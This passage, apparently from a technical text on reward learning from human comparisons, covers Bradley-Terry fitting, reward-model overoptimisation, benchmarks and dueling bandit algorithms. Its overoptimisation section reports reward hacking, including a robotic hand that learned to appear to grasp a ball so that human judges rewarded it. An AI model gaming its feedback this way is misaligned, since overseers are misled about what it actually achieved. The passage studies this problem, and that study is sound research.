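The gains were smaller when Whitfill and Slocum fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model. On new pairs, the version trained on payments favoured the preferred response 51.6% of the time and the DPO version 51.1%. Weighting each pair by the labeler's payment widened the gap to 56.7% versus 52.8%, but this measure suits the version trained to predict payments. On pairs that differed only in style, the DPO version did better, at 66.7% versus 55.6%. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark that compares models with GPT-4, the version trained on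 payments won only 5.9% of comparisons and the DPO version 3.8%. The three-prompt test is better evidence that strength of preference helps, because it was judged against the labelers' overall choices, which were separate from the payments.

Comparisons don't show whether either option is good. A labeler who picks the less dangerous of two bad medical answers leaves the same record as one who picks the better of two good answers. If the system has to decide whether to show an answer at all, someone needs to rate answers against a fixed standard.

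### Asking for both

Ratings and comparisons have complementary weaknesses, which suggests using both. Suppose an employer wants the best 5 of 200 applicants. Comparing all 19,900 possible pairs would mostly waste time, since it hardly matters which of two weak applicants is weaker. Giving each applicant a thumbs-up or thumbs-down quickly removes most of the weak ones, but it can't separate twenty people who all received a thumbs-up. The employer can then compare those twenty with each other, which involves only 190 pairs.

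Goldberger and Rudi (2026), in *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators*, build a method on this pattern. At each step, it chooses the rating or comparison expected to reduce serious selection mistakes the most for the effort involved. In simulations, it beat the few existing alternatives. They warn against counting every reduction in uncertainty as progress, a mistake they made themselves, because it leads a method to collect too many ratings. Unlike comparisons, ratings reveal the average quality of the pool, but knowing that average doesn't help anyone choose the top five.

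Fageot and colleagues fit ratings and comparisons together by treating a rating as a comparison with an imaginary item of neutral quality. They estimate that item's position along with the real items' scores. They tested the approach on simulated judgments of 100 items. When ratings and comparisons took the same effort to collect, pairs were chosen at random and every item mattered equally, mixing the two didn't improve the results, and comparisons alone did slightly better.

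Mixing comparisons and ratings helped once they changed those conditions. They made each comparison use three or eight times as much of the budget as a rating, measured accuracy mainly on the top items, and used early ratings to choose which pairs to compare. In one version, where the method also used which of five groups each item belonged to, either kind of feedback alone gave a weighted correlation of about 0.6 with the true scores. Splitting the budget between the two raised the correlation above 0.9, and any split that gave each at least a tenth worked about equally well.

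The budget in that version would have covered 1,000 ratings of every item, far more than most teams could collect. The gains were smaller with smaller budgets. The simulation also assumes that comparisons cost more than ratings. The Mechanical Turk times support this for taglines but not for distances.

### Demonstrations, corrections and descriptions

A person who can do the task may not need to judge anything. She can instead demonstrate the task or correct what the system did, for example by pushing a robot's arm to a better position. A correction implies a comparison, because the corrected behaviour is presumably better than the original.

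Demonstrating a behavior requires more skill than judging it. A wearer with impaired legs can say which exoskeleton gait feels better but can't demonstrate the gait she wants. Designers can also combine the two methods, starting with demonstrations and using comparisons to improve on them. Ouyang and colleagues trained their models first on demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts and then on rankings for about 33,000. Labelers preferred the resulting models to those trained on demonstrations alone.

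In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) tested six kinds of feedback in ten simulated environments, including walking bodies, a robot arm and cars on a highway. The six were ratings from 1 to 10, comparisons, demonstrations, corrections, descriptions and comparisons of descriptions. A description, such as "braking hard on an empty road is bad", gives a value to a class of situations and actions. For each kind, they generated 10,000 pieces of feedback, trained a reward model on them and trained an agent on that model. They repeated this with five separate datasets.

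Both kinds of feedback based on descriptions generally gave the best results, though demonstrations did best in a swimming task. Other kinds of feedback matched or surpassed comparisons across the environments. Adding noise hurt ratings and comparisons more than it hurt descriptions. Averaging the six reward models worked as well as the best single kind of feedback for one simulated runner, but no better than a typical single kind for a two-legged walker.

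A program, rather than people, computed all the feedback from the true reward. It could give a precise average value for each class of situations, which a person would struggle to do. The results therefore show how much a system can learn from each kind of feedback when the feedback is good, but not which kind people can provide well.

### Which feedback to ask for

The table is for cases where nobody can measure the reward. If two rows apply, a small pilot of both kinds of feedback will usually be more informative than general evidence, because the advantage of comparing varied so much between tasks.

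| Situation | Ask for | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|
| People see which option is better but have no feel for a number | Comparisons | They don't show how much better |
| Different people judge different items | Comparisons, or ratings with plenty of overlap between raters | Averages can reverse the order |
| The goal is a fine ranking of similar items | Comparisons | Answers on close pairs are noisy |
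| The system must decide whether an option is good enough | Ratings against a written standard | Raters may read the standard differently |
| There are many items and only the top few matter | Ratings first, then comparisons among the leaders | One unlucky rating can remove a good item |
| Some improvements matter far more than others | Comparisons with a stated payment or other measure of strength | Stated payments may differ from real ones |
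| Someone can do the task well | Demonstrations, then comparisons to improve on them | The demonstrator may have habits not worth copying |
| The system is nearly right and the fault is easy to fix | Corrections | People need a practical way to make the change |

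## Fitting a reward to comparisons and checking it

Once people have compared the options, a system has to turn their answers into a reward. The standard method is maximum likelihood, which means choosing the numbers that make people's actual answers as probable as possible. In the Bradley-Terry model, a judge who picks option w over option l in context x had probability σ(r(x, w) − r(x, l)) of doing so, where σ is the logistic function. The probability of the whole dataset is the product of these terms. Multiplying thousands of small numbers is awkward, so statisticians add their logarithms instead, which gives the log-likelihood:

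L(r) = Σ log σ(r(x, w) − r(x, l))

The sum runs over all the answers, and the fitted reward is the function r that makes L largest.

### A worked example

Suppose A beats B in 70 of 100 comparisons and B beats C in 60 of 100. If g is A's reward minus B's, the comparisons between A and B contribute 70 log σ(g) + 30 log σ(−g) to the log-likelihood. This expression has slope 70 − 100σ(g), so it peaks where σ(g) = 0.7, which gives g = ln(7/3) ≈ 0.85. By the same calculation, B's fitted reward exceeds C's by ln(3/2) ≈ 0.41.

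The log-likelihood depends only on the differences between rewards, so adding the same constant to every reward leaves the predicted choices unchanged. The analyst therefore has to fix that constant by convention. Setting C to 0 puts B at 0.41 and A at 1.25, while making the three rewards sum to zero puts A at 0.70, B at −0.15 and C at −0.55.

A lies 1.25 above C, so the model predicts that A beats C 78% of the time, although nobody has compared them. With only 100 comparisons per pair, the 95% interval around this prediction runs from about 66% to 86%. If people then choose A over C in only 55 of 100 comparisons, the model doesn't fit. Refitting it to all 300 answers spreads the error across the three pairs:

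| Pair | Observed | Predicted from the first two pairs | Predicted after refitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 70% | 70% | 62% |
| B over C | 60% | 60% | 52% |
| A over C | 55% | 78% | 63% |

Every prediction is now off by about 8 percentage points. If the Bradley-Terry model were true, a misfit this large would occur in about one dataset in 300. Collecting more answers would not fix the misfit. Perhaps the judges think about sweetness when they compare A with B and about texture when they compare A with C. If so, no single number per option can describe their choices.

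### Fitting a neural network

Few responses from a language model appear in more than one comparison, so fitting a separate reward to each response would be useless. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes the usual solution, which is to replace the final layer of a trained language model with one that outputs a single number. The rest of the network turns a prompt and response into a list of features (4,096 for LLaMA 7B), and the new layer computes their weighted sum. If the features stay fixed, maximum likelihood becomes logistic regression on the difference between the two responses' features. Engineers usually adjust the whole network instead, using a small batch of comparisons at a time.

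In an example from PRISM, a user asked who the South African president was. One model replied "Jacob Zuma", but the user preferred a reply that named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions can change. If the network already scores the preferred reply 1 unit higher, it gives this choice a probability of 73%, and the training step widens the gap in proportion to the missing 27%. At a gap of 5, the missing part is less than 1%, so the step barely changes the gap. This comparison alone isn't enough to tell whether the user liked the correct name, the caution or the extra length. The network can learn this only from other comparisons in which these features vary separately.

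### What the answers leave undetermined

The fitted reward includes an arbitrary constant for each context, such as a prompt, just as each exoskeleton wearer has her own zero point. If a team looks for its model's weak spots by listing the prompts with the lowest average reward, it may only find those with the lowest constants. It can avoid this by comparing each response's reward with the rewards of a baseline model's responses to the same prompt.

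The scale of the fitted reward depends on how noisy the judges are. Suppose two panels have the same latent reward, but the first picks A over B 70% of the time and the second, which is tired, does so only 60% of the time. The fitted gap between A and B is 0.85 for the first panel and 0.41 for the second. If we write the probability as σ((r(a) − r(b)) / β), where β is the amount of noise, doubling β and every reward leaves the probability unchanged. Analysts usually set β to 1, so rewards are measured in units of the noise.

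An unknown link function is worse, because it distorts large reward gaps more than small ones. The reward gap implied by a 99% preference is 5.4 times the gap implied by a 70% preference under the logistic link, but 4.4 times under Thurstone's normal link.

Large gaps are hard to measure even when the link is known. If A wins 60 of 100 comparisons, the 95% interval for the gap runs from about 0 to 0.8. If A wins 99 of 100, it runs from 2.9 to 8.3. If A wins all 100, the log-likelihood has no maximum, since a bigger gap always fits slightly better. Software usually prevents this with a penalty on large rewards, and the penalty then mostly determines the estimated gap.

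The information a comparison gives about the reward gap between two options is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the better option wins. Measuring a gap of 5 as precisely as a gap near 0 therefore takes about 38 times as many comparisons. *Provably Efficient RLHF Pipeline* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2025) quotes a standard bound on the error in the fitted weights that grows in proportion to 1/(p(1 − p)) at the largest gap the model allows. This factor is 4 at a gap of 0, 150 at a gap of 5 and about 22,000 at a gap of 10. The bound is a worst case, but it explains why a reward model can be good at ordering responses but poor at estimating how far apart they are.

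If people compare A with B and C with D, but never compare across the two pairs, the data don't show how the rewards of one pair relate to those of the other. A neural network will still score all four, because it gives similar texts similar scores. The difference it predicts between texts from different pairs is a guess, and its accuracy depends on how closely those texts resemble others that people have compared.

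### Identifiability when behaviour takes many steps

With robots and game characters, people often compare two short clips, but the reward has to give credit to individual steps. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) examines when such a reward can be recovered in principle. It calls a preference model identifiable if unlimited comparisons generated by that model are enough to recover a reward that leads to the same best policies as the true one.

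*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows that unlimited comparisons can determine the reward of every step that can occur. This holds if a clip's value is the discounted sum of its step rewards, and judges follow the Bradley-Terry model and compare clips of every length and starting point. These comparisons determine even the additive constant, because some of them are between a single step and an empty clip, which is worth zero.

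If every clip is a complete run from a starting state, the comparisons leave more of the reward undetermined. Suppose a robot has to pick up a cup before delivering it, and every clip shows a full delivery. The comparisons can't determine whether the reward belongs to the pick-up or the delivery, because moving it from one to the other leaves every clip's total the same. This ambiguity is harmless for training in the same environment, since the best policy stays the same.

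When outcomes are uncertain, judges who make Bradley-Terry mistakes are more useful than perfect judges, who reveal only an order. In the worked example, suppose a robot can either get B for certain or take an even chance of A or C. If the rewards for A, B and C are 1.25, 0.41 and 0, the gamble is worth 0.63 on average, which is more than B, so the robot should take it. If every judge had always preferred A to B and B to C, B's reward could lie anywhere between the other two, and nobody could tell which choice was better.

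This advantage depends on the exact form of the noise. Skalse and colleagues point out that many other kinds of noise would not reveal the size of the gaps, and that human data rarely match such assumptions perfectly. Comparisons also can't determine the reward of steps that never occur in the training environment. For example, a reward learned in a simulator where cups don't break gives no reliable guidance about breaking them.

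### Checking a reward that has no true value

The simplest check is to set some comparisons aside before fitting and count how often the reward model ranks the chosen response higher. The split should be by prompt, because comparisons taken from one ranking share responses, and a random split would put the same responses in both the training and test sets. This check catches a model trained on meaningless labels, since such a model would match about half of the test labels.

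No reward model can predict every comparison correctly if the raters disagree with each other, so its accuracy should be compared with the highest accuracy possible. The InstructGPT contractors agreed with each other 73% of the time. If every pair were equally difficult, this would mean that 84% of them choose the more popular response in each pair, because 0.84² + 0.16² is about 0.73. A model that always predicted the popular response would be right 84% of the time. If instead 45% of pairs were obvious and the rest were coin tosses, the contractors would agree about as often, but no model could be right more than about 73% of the time.

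A reward model that scores 73% might therefore be perfect or fall 11 points short. Asking many raters about each test pair resolves this, because it shows which pairs are close. The team can also use those answers to check calibration. Among pairs where the model gives one response an 80% chance of winning, that response should win about 80% of the time.

Cycles are another sign that no single reward fits, but some occur by chance. If a judge compares A with B, B with C and A with C by tossing a coin, a quarter of her triples will be circular. In the worked example, 19% of triples would be circular even if the model were exactly right and A beat C 78% of the time. A team should therefore compare the number of cycles with the number its fitted model predicts. Cycles alone are a weak test. In the 55% result, most people still preferred A to C, so the majority choices contained no cycle even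 though the model was wrong.

None of these checks shows whether the reward is good enough to train on. For that, a team has to train a policy and ask people to compare its responses to new prompts with a baseline's, without knowing which system produced which. Reliably telling a 55% win rate from 50% takes about 800 independent comparisons. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends such comparisons for the final system, along with safety tests and prompts designed to make it fail.

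Judges will miss the same flaws in new comparisons as in the old ones, though. If they overlooked invented facts in fluent summaries, they will overlook them again when they compare the trained policy with the baseline. A measurable outcome that should improve along with the reward can reveal this. For summaries, the team could give readers only the summary and count how many questions about the original text they answer correctly. The count can't replace the reward, because a list of facts might score well but be unpleasant to read. But if the learned reward rises while the count falls, the team should find out why.

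### Overoptimisation

Held-out agreement measures how well a reward model ranks responses like those that people compared. Training the policy then shifts its responses towards those with a high learned reward, both good ones and ones that the reward model overrates. If this goes on long enough, it leads to what researchers call overoptimisation, where the learned reward keeps rising while people judge that the responses have stopped improving and then that they are getting worse.

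Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the first careful measurements. Human labels would have cost too much, so they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model in place of people and called its scores the gold reward. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, marking the response with the higher gold reward as preferred. On these labels they trained smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a policy against each small model and used the gold reward to check whether the policy's responses had really improved.

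They optimised using best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning. Best-of-n sampling draws n responses from the policy and keeps the one with the highest learned reward, while reinforcement learning changes the policy itself. They measured how far each method had moved from the original policy by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two policies give every response the same probability and grows as they differ. For best-of-n, the divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n, or about 5.9 for n = 1,000.

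With d as the square root of the KL divergence, these formulas described the gold reward:

- Best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Here α sets how fast the gold reward rises at first, and β sets how strongly the curve bends down. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose this formula after seeing results up to n = 1,000, then tested it up to n = 60,000, where it still held.

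The rise and the fall have different explanations. Suppose the learned reward equals the true reward plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed with the same spread. A response with a learned reward 2 units above average then has an expected true reward only 1 unit above average, because responses with high learned rewards tend to have errors in their favour. The true reward still rises, but more slowly than the learned reward. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to responses outside the range of the training data. If longer answers were better in every comparison the reward model saw, it may keep rewarding length well beyond the point where extra length helps.

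Larger reward models and more comparisons gave higher gold rewards, though the reward models were barely better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Using four times as many comparisons helped, but going through the same comparisons four times didn't. Many systems subtract a penalty from the reward for moving away from the original policy, but in these experiments the penalty worked no better than stopping early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

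They also considered collecting new comparisons as the policy changes. If training covers the distance d in k equal stages, with a new reward model for each, their formula for reinforcement learning predicts a gain of βd log k. This assumes that α and β stay the same at every stage, which they did not test.

The main weakness of the experiment is that the gold reward comes from a network rather than a person, so it doesn't reproduce all the ways real labels can be wrong. Gao and colleagues mention a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to appear to grasp a ball without grasping it. A reward model that predicted those human judgments perfectly would still have rewarded the trick, which a contact sensor would have exposed.

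The same pattern appeared in later experiments with methods such as DPO. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's preferences as a stand-in for the true reward, and the 2022 formula for reinforcement learning fitted those preferences well.

### How far to optimise

Gao and colleagues could not find a clean rule for how the amount of data affects the curve. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, the best achievable gain grows roughly as

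√min(log M, K)

M comparisons involve at most 2M responses and give no information about any others. No method can do better than finding the best of those 2M, and the maximum of m normally distributed values grows only as √(2 ln m). Increasing the number of comparisons a hundredfold, from 3,000 to 300,000, raises this limit by about a quarter. The formula also suggests that K, which sets how far to optimise, should grow with the logarithm of M. If K is smaller, the policy leaves some of the information in the comparisons unused, and if it is larger, the policy starts to exploit errors.

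Aouad and colleagues tested how peak gold reward depends on M, using a gold reward model of 70 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For their smallest reward model, √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold reward, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. Plain log M explained 99.0%, so returns clearly diminish, but the experiment barely distinguishes the two logarithmic formulas. The advantage of √log M was clearer for larger reward models. The experiments used no human labels, and they used best-of-n and a reweighting of sampled responses instead of training a policy.

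### What reward-model benchmarks predict

Training a policy for every candidate reward model takes a lot of compute, so teams often choose a reward model by its score on a benchmark. The usual score is ranking accuracy, the share of test items on which the model gives the correct response the highest reward.

A reward model with high accuracy can still lead to a bad result. Suppose it ranks 999 responses in 1,000 correctly but gives its top score to the remaining one, which is terrible. A system that samples 1,000 responses and picks the one with the highest score will then pick a terrible response 63% of the time. *CriticHack* (2026) reports a similar problem in a reward model that judges robots from images. The model performed well on average but poorly on the outcomes that optimisation made more common.

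*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tested how well a benchmark predicts results. Its benchmark has 1,865 prompts covering areas such as factual accuracy, mathematics and safety. On most of them, a reward model has to pick the one correct response out of four, so guessing scores 25%. The best model it lists averaged 84.1% overall, but scored only 66.3% on following precise instructions, such as answering without the letter u.

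The benchmark was a good predictor of how well reward models performed in best-of-n sampling. Malik and colleagues used 113 reward models to choose among 16 responses to each prompt, and benchmark scores correlated at 0.87 with the quality of the chosen responses. They then trained policies by reinforcement learning with 17 of the reward models. Low benchmark scores roughly predicted poor results, but reward models scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced about equally good policies.

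Some top-scoring reward models produced poor policies. This happened when the reward model and the policy started from different versions of the underlying language model or were trained on different prompts. Malik and colleagues therefore advise teams to apply the method behind a high-scoring reward model to their own system instead of downloading the model.

The benchmark also relies mostly on responses that someone could check for correctness. That makes its labels more dependable, but a high score is weaker evidence of performance on tasks such as judging whether a poem is moving, where nobody can say which response is correct.

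Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, offer an explanation for why a reward model's ranking accuracy is only weakly linked to the results of reinforcement learning. Ranking accuracy counts all errors equally, but their effects on training differ. An error on a response that the policy almost never writes has little effect, and underrating a mediocre response can even help. Suppose a policy writes a mediocre response with reward 0.5 in 30% of cases, an excellent one with reward 1 in 1%, and responses with reward 0 otherwise. The average reward is then 0.16. In the simplest version of their model, training pushes a response up in proportion to its probability times the amount by which its reward exceeds this average. The mediocre response gets about twelve times the push of the excellent one, and the policy can get stuck on it. A reward model that wrongly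 scored the mediocre response 0 would avoid this.

Shang and colleagues built versions of ranking accuracy that take such effects into account. These usually predicted the trained policy's performance better than ordinary accuracy did, though the correlation could still be weak. *R-Align* (2026) evaluates reward models that write out their reasons before giving a verdict. The accuracy of the verdicts alone only weakly predicted the trained policy's performance. On one benchmark, HelpSteer3, a score that also took the reasons into account had a correlation of 0.947 with that performance.

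Results for individual tastes are less encouraging. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) compares its ranking of reward models with their ranking by results after reinforcement learning. The two rankings agree closely, at 0.93, on a measure that gives most weight to the top places, but their ordinary rank correlation over the whole list is only 0.37. The two older benchmarks in the comparison did worse on that correlation, at 0.03 and 0.14. A team choosing between two decent reward models would still have to train a policy with each and ask people which results they prefer.

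## How dueling bandits find the best option from comparisons

A system that is already serving people can choose each comparison based on earlier answers, whereas fitting a reward takes the comparisons as given. In the standard example, from Yue and colleagues, a company has just installed a search tool on its internal website. Suppose the tool has three methods for ranking documents, A, B and C, and nobody knows which one suits the staff. For each query, the tool can mix results from two methods in one list and treat the clicks as a vote between them. But employees are doing real searches, and results from a poor method make it harder for them to find what they need. The dueling bandit problem is to find the best option while showing people the others as little as possible.

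### Why averages are not enough

An ordinary bandit algorithm tracks the average payoff of each option. The upper confidence bound (UCB) algorithm, for example, adds a bonus to each average, with larger bonuses for options it has tried less often, and picks the option with the highest total. This works because an option's average payoff doesn't depend on what else the algorithm has tried.

The search tool records which method wins each comparison but not the payoffs, and a method's win rate depends on its opponents. Suppose A beats B 60% of the time, B beats C 60% of the time, and A beats C 70% of the time. B's win rate will be about 60% if nearly all its comparisons were with C, and about 40% if they were all with A. In the first case, if A has been compared only with B, A's win rate will also be about 60%, and the win rates won't show which of the two methods is better.

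Drawing each opponent at random would fix this. Every method would then have a stable win rate, called its Borda score, and an ordinary bandit algorithm could look for the highest one. *Relative Upper Confidence Bound for the K-Armed Dueling Bandit Problem* (Zoghi, Whiteson and colleagues, 2014) points out that finding the method with the highest Borda score requires no special algorithm. But that method may lose to another when people compare the two directly. Random opponents also burden users, because half of each list comes from a method the tool picked without regard to quality.

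### Rounds and regret

In a dueling bandit problem, an algorithm has K options and a horizon of T rounds. In each round it picks two options, or the same option twice, and sees which one wins. The chance that option a beats option b is

P(a beats b) = 1/2 + ε(a, b)

where ε(a, b) is a's margin over b. A margin of 0.1 means that a wins 60% of the time. The margins are unknown but stay the same throughout, and each outcome is independent of the others.

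Regret normally means the best option's average payoff minus the payoff received, summed over all rounds. That definition is no use when nobody sees a payoff. Yue and colleagues instead ask how likely users would have been to prefer the best option to the ones they were shown. If b* is the best option and the algorithm shows b₁ and b₂ in round t, then

- Strong regret = Σ [ε(b*, b₁) + ε(b*, b₂)]
- Weak regret = Σ min{ε(b*, b₁), ε(b*, b₂)}

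with both sums running over the T rounds. In the example, A is the best method, and each pair adds these amounts:

| Methods shown | Strong regret | Weak regret |
|---|---|---|
| A and A | 0 | 0 |
| A and B | 0.1 | 0 |
| A and C | 0.2 | 0 |
| B and C | 0.3 | 0.1 |

Strong regret suits a mixed list of search results, where the user has to read results from both methods, while weak regret suits a choice between two restaurants, where the diner can ignore the worse suggestion. Definitions of regret vary between papers. Zoghi and colleagues use the average of the two margins, which is half the strong regret, and Busa-Fekete and colleagues use "strong" for the larger margin.

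The algorithm can't observe its regret under any of these definitions. When it shows B and C, it adds 0.3 to its strong regret, but the clicks provide information only about how B compares with C. Showing A twice adds no regret but provides no information, so the algorithm has to incur some regret to learn.

These definitions of regret, like the comparisons they are based on, do not measure how strongly people prefer one option to another. Choosing a method that everyone finds slightly worse than A adds as much regret as choosing one that returns nothing useful.

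### Interleaved Filter

Yue and colleagues designed an algorithm called Interleaved Filter, which works by elimination:

1. Pick one option at random as the candidate.
2. Compare the candidate once with each remaining rival, then go round again, keeping a separate win rate for each rival.
3. Drop a rival as soon as the candidate is clearly better.
4. If a rival is clearly better than the candidate, drop the candidate and put that rival in its place. Also drop every rival that was losing to the old candidate, even if the result wasn't yet clear. Then start the records afresh.
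5. When one option remains, show it alone for the rest of the rounds.

"Clearly better" has an exact meaning. After t comparisons between two options, the win rate must differ from one half by more than

√(ln(1/δ) / t), where δ = 1/(TK²)

With 3 options and a horizon of 10,000, δ is 1/90,000 and ln(1/δ) is about 11.4. Finding the better of two options therefore takes about 11.4/0.1² ≈ 1,140 comparisons when the margin is 0.1, and about 285 when it is 0.2.

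An ordinary 95% confidence interval would be narrow enough to detect a margin of 0.1 after about 96 comparisons. But the algorithm checks after every comparison, which makes a false result more likely, and a wrong choice would last for the rest of the horizon. The stricter threshold keeps the probability of any mistake below 1/T. A mistake can add at most T to the strong regret, so mistakes add at most about 1 on average.

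The table follows the search tool from each possible starting candidate, assuming that win rates stay close to their true values.

| First candidate | What happens | Comparisons | Strong regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A eliminates C after 285 comparisons and B after 1,140 | 1,425 | 171 |
| B | B loses to A after 1,140 comparisons, having met C equally often | 2,280 | 456 |
| C | C loses to A after 285 comparisons, having met B equally often; A then needs 1,140 to eliminate B | 1,710 | 257 |

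After that, the tool shows only A, and its regret stops growing. If it had compared random pairs of different methods for all 10,000 rounds, its strong regret would have been about 2,000.

A close rival adds more total regret than a distant one. When A is the candidate, each comparison with B adds 0.1 regret and each comparison with C adds 0.2, but A needs four times as many comparisons to eliminate B as to eliminate C. The number of comparisons grows as 1/ε² and the regret from each is proportional to ε, so the total grows as 1/ε.

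Interleaved Filter compares the candidate with all its rivals in turn, instead of finishing with one rival before starting on the next, which keeps it from spending too long on two bad options. If two poor methods differ by a margin of only 0.01, finding the better one would take about 114,000 comparisons, far more than the horizon allows, and users would see poor results throughout. A knockout tournament could get stuck comparing such a pair. Interleaved Filter also compares the best method with the same candidate during that time, so the best method soon replaces it.

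### What the guarantee requires

The guarantee for Interleaved Filter rests on three assumptions about the margins:

- **Total order.** The options form a single ranking, and each option beats every option below it more than half the time.
- **Strong stochastic transitivity.** If a ranks above b and b above c, then ε(a, c) is at least as large as both ε(a, b) and ε(b, c).
- **Stochastic triangle inequality.** In the same case, ε(a, c) is at most ε(a, b) + ε(b, c).

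If A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 60% of the time, these assumptions imply that A beats C between 60% and 70% of the time. The Bradley-Terry model gives 69%. Both this model and Thurstone's model with independent errors of equal variance always satisfy all three assumptions.

Strong stochastic transitivity makes the early eliminations in step 4 safe. A rival better than the new candidate should have beaten the old candidate at least as often as the new one did, so it is very unlikely to have been losing. The triangle inequality limits the regret from comparing a candidate with a worse rival, because the best option's margin over that rival is at most the sum of the best option's margin over the candidate and the candidate's margin over the rival.

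Under these assumptions, the expected regret of Interleaved Filter, whether strong or weak, is

O((K/ε) log T)

where ε is the best option's margin over the second best. The O means that regret grows no faster than this expression, apart from a constant factor. One match contributes regret on the order of (log T)/ε, and the algorithm plays on the order of K matches. It needs few candidates because each new one is better than the last and often skips over many others. Even if the first candidate is the worst of 100 options, the proof's cautious model gives an average of only about six candidates. Without the early eliminations, the number of matches would grow as K log K instead of K.

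The number of comparisons needed to tell which of two options is better depends much less on the horizon T than on the margin between them. At a margin of 0.1, raising T from 10,000 to 100 million increases the number from about 1,140 to about 2,060.

Yue and colleagues also proved a matching lower bound, so no algorithm can improve on this rate by more than a constant factor in every problem that meets the assumptions. Suppose every option beats all those below it by the same margin ε. Before an algorithm can safely ignore an option, it has to rule out that the option is the best, which takes on the order of (log T)/ε² comparisons involving that option. Each comparison adds at least ε to the regret, so ruling out K − 1 options again gives a total on the order of (K/ε) log T.

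This lower bound applies to strong regret. Weak regret can stop growing, because an algorithm can keep testing other options without adding to it as long as one of the two options it shows is the best. Busa-Fekete and colleagues describe an algorithm called Winner Stays, in which the winner of each comparison is compared next with a randomly chosen option that has not yet been used in the current cycle. Its expected weak regret stays below a limit that depends on the number of options but not on T.

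### When preferences have no order

Real preferences often violate the assumptions behind Interleaved Filter. *Reducing Dueling Bandits to Cardinal Bandits* (Ailon, Karnin and Joachims, 2014) uses a table of preferences between six rankers, estimated from a working search engine. Ranker C beat D 54% of the time and D beat E 54% of the time, but C beat E only 51% of the time. Strong stochastic transitivity, one of those assumptions, would require C to beat E at least 54% of the time.

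The assumption of a total order can also fail, even when every user is consistent. Suppose a third of users rank three methods in the order A, B, C, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B. Then two thirds of users prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. The group's preferences are intransitive because they form a cycle, so no method can be ranked first.

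Zoghi and colleagues checked how common this is with data on 64 search rankers, looking at subsets of different sizes. Larger subsets were less likely to have a total order, because a single cycle prevents one. But at every size, more than 97% of subsets had one ranker that beat each of the others more than half the time, and a cycle among the others doesn't change which ranker is best.

### Four definitions of the best option

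An option that beats every other option more than half the time is called a Condorcet winner. There may not be one, so researchers also use definitions that always give an answer. *Advancements in Dueling Bandits* (2018), a survey of the field, describes the main ones:

- The **Copeland winner** is the option that beats the largest number of others. Several options can tie.
- The **Borda winner** is the option with the highest Borda score.
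- The **von Neumann winner** is a set of probabilities for choosing among the options. An option drawn from it wins at least half the time, on average, whatever the opponent.

When a Condorcet winner exists, it is also the Copeland winner, and the von Neumann winner chooses it every time. The Borda winner can be a different option. Suppose A beats B and C 51% of the time each, and B beats C 95% of the time:

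| | Against A | Against B | Against C | Options beaten | Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 51% | 51% | 2 | 51% |
| B | 49% | – | 95% | 1 | 72% |
| C | 49% | 5% | – | 0 | 27% |

A is the Condorcet winner, but B has the highest Borda score. Zoghi and colleagues prefer the Condorcet winner because users who can choose between A and B will choose A slightly more often, and how either fares against C is then irrelevant. Without C, A would win by both definitions.

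In practice, however, B might be the safer choice. A horizon of 10,000 is too short to establish, by Interleaved Filter's standard, that A is better than B or C. A also beats both by the same margin of 0.01, so an algorithm that settled on C would have the same low regret measured against A as one that settled on B, even though 95% of users prefer B to C.

With answers from the same people, a Bradley-Terry reward fitted to enough random pairs would put B first, since it follows the Borda scores, while a dueling bandit algorithm that looks for the Condorcet winner would eventually choose A.

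*Advancements in Dueling Bandits* also gives an example with six options and no Condorcet winner. A beats B 53% of the time, B beats C 53% of the time, and C beats A 52% of the time, while all three beat D, E and F. A, B and C each beat four options, so they tie as Copeland winners. The Borda winner is A, with a score of 55.6%. The von Neumann winner is a random mix of A (3/8), B (1/4) and C (3/8), which has an even chance against A, B or C and better than even odds against D, E or F.

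The von Neumann winner is the only one of these choices that no opponent can beat on average, but using it requires the system to keep switching between options. Switching is easy for a search engine but could be unpleasant for someone using an exoskeleton. Saha and Krishnamurthy's method looks for a von Neumann winner in each context.

### Relative Upper Confidence Bound

Beat the Mean, a 2011 algorithm, relaxes the assumption of strong stochastic transitivity. It compares options with random opponents and repeatedly eliminates the option with the lowest Borda score. If the scores are accurate, this can't remove the Condorcet winner, because a Condorcet winner scores above 50% and some other option must then score below 50%.

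Beat the Mean still requires a total order, and the user must also supply a number, γ, that measures how badly strong stochastic transitivity fails. For the table in which B beats C 95% of the time, γ must be at least 45. The guaranteed limit on regret grows as γ⁷, which is nearly 400 billion for γ = 45. Zoghi and colleagues warn that if the user sets γ too low, the algorithm can mistake the Borda winner for the Condorcet winner.

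Zoghi and colleagues' own algorithm, Relative Upper Confidence Bound (RUCB), assumes only that a Condorcet winner exists. It adapts the idea behind UCB, which is to give an option the benefit of the doubt until there is enough evidence against it. In round t, it does the following:

1. For each ordered pair of options, calculate an optimistic estimate of the chance that i beats j. This is i's win rate against j plus a bonus of √(α ln t / n), where n is the number of times the two have met and α is a setting above 0.5.
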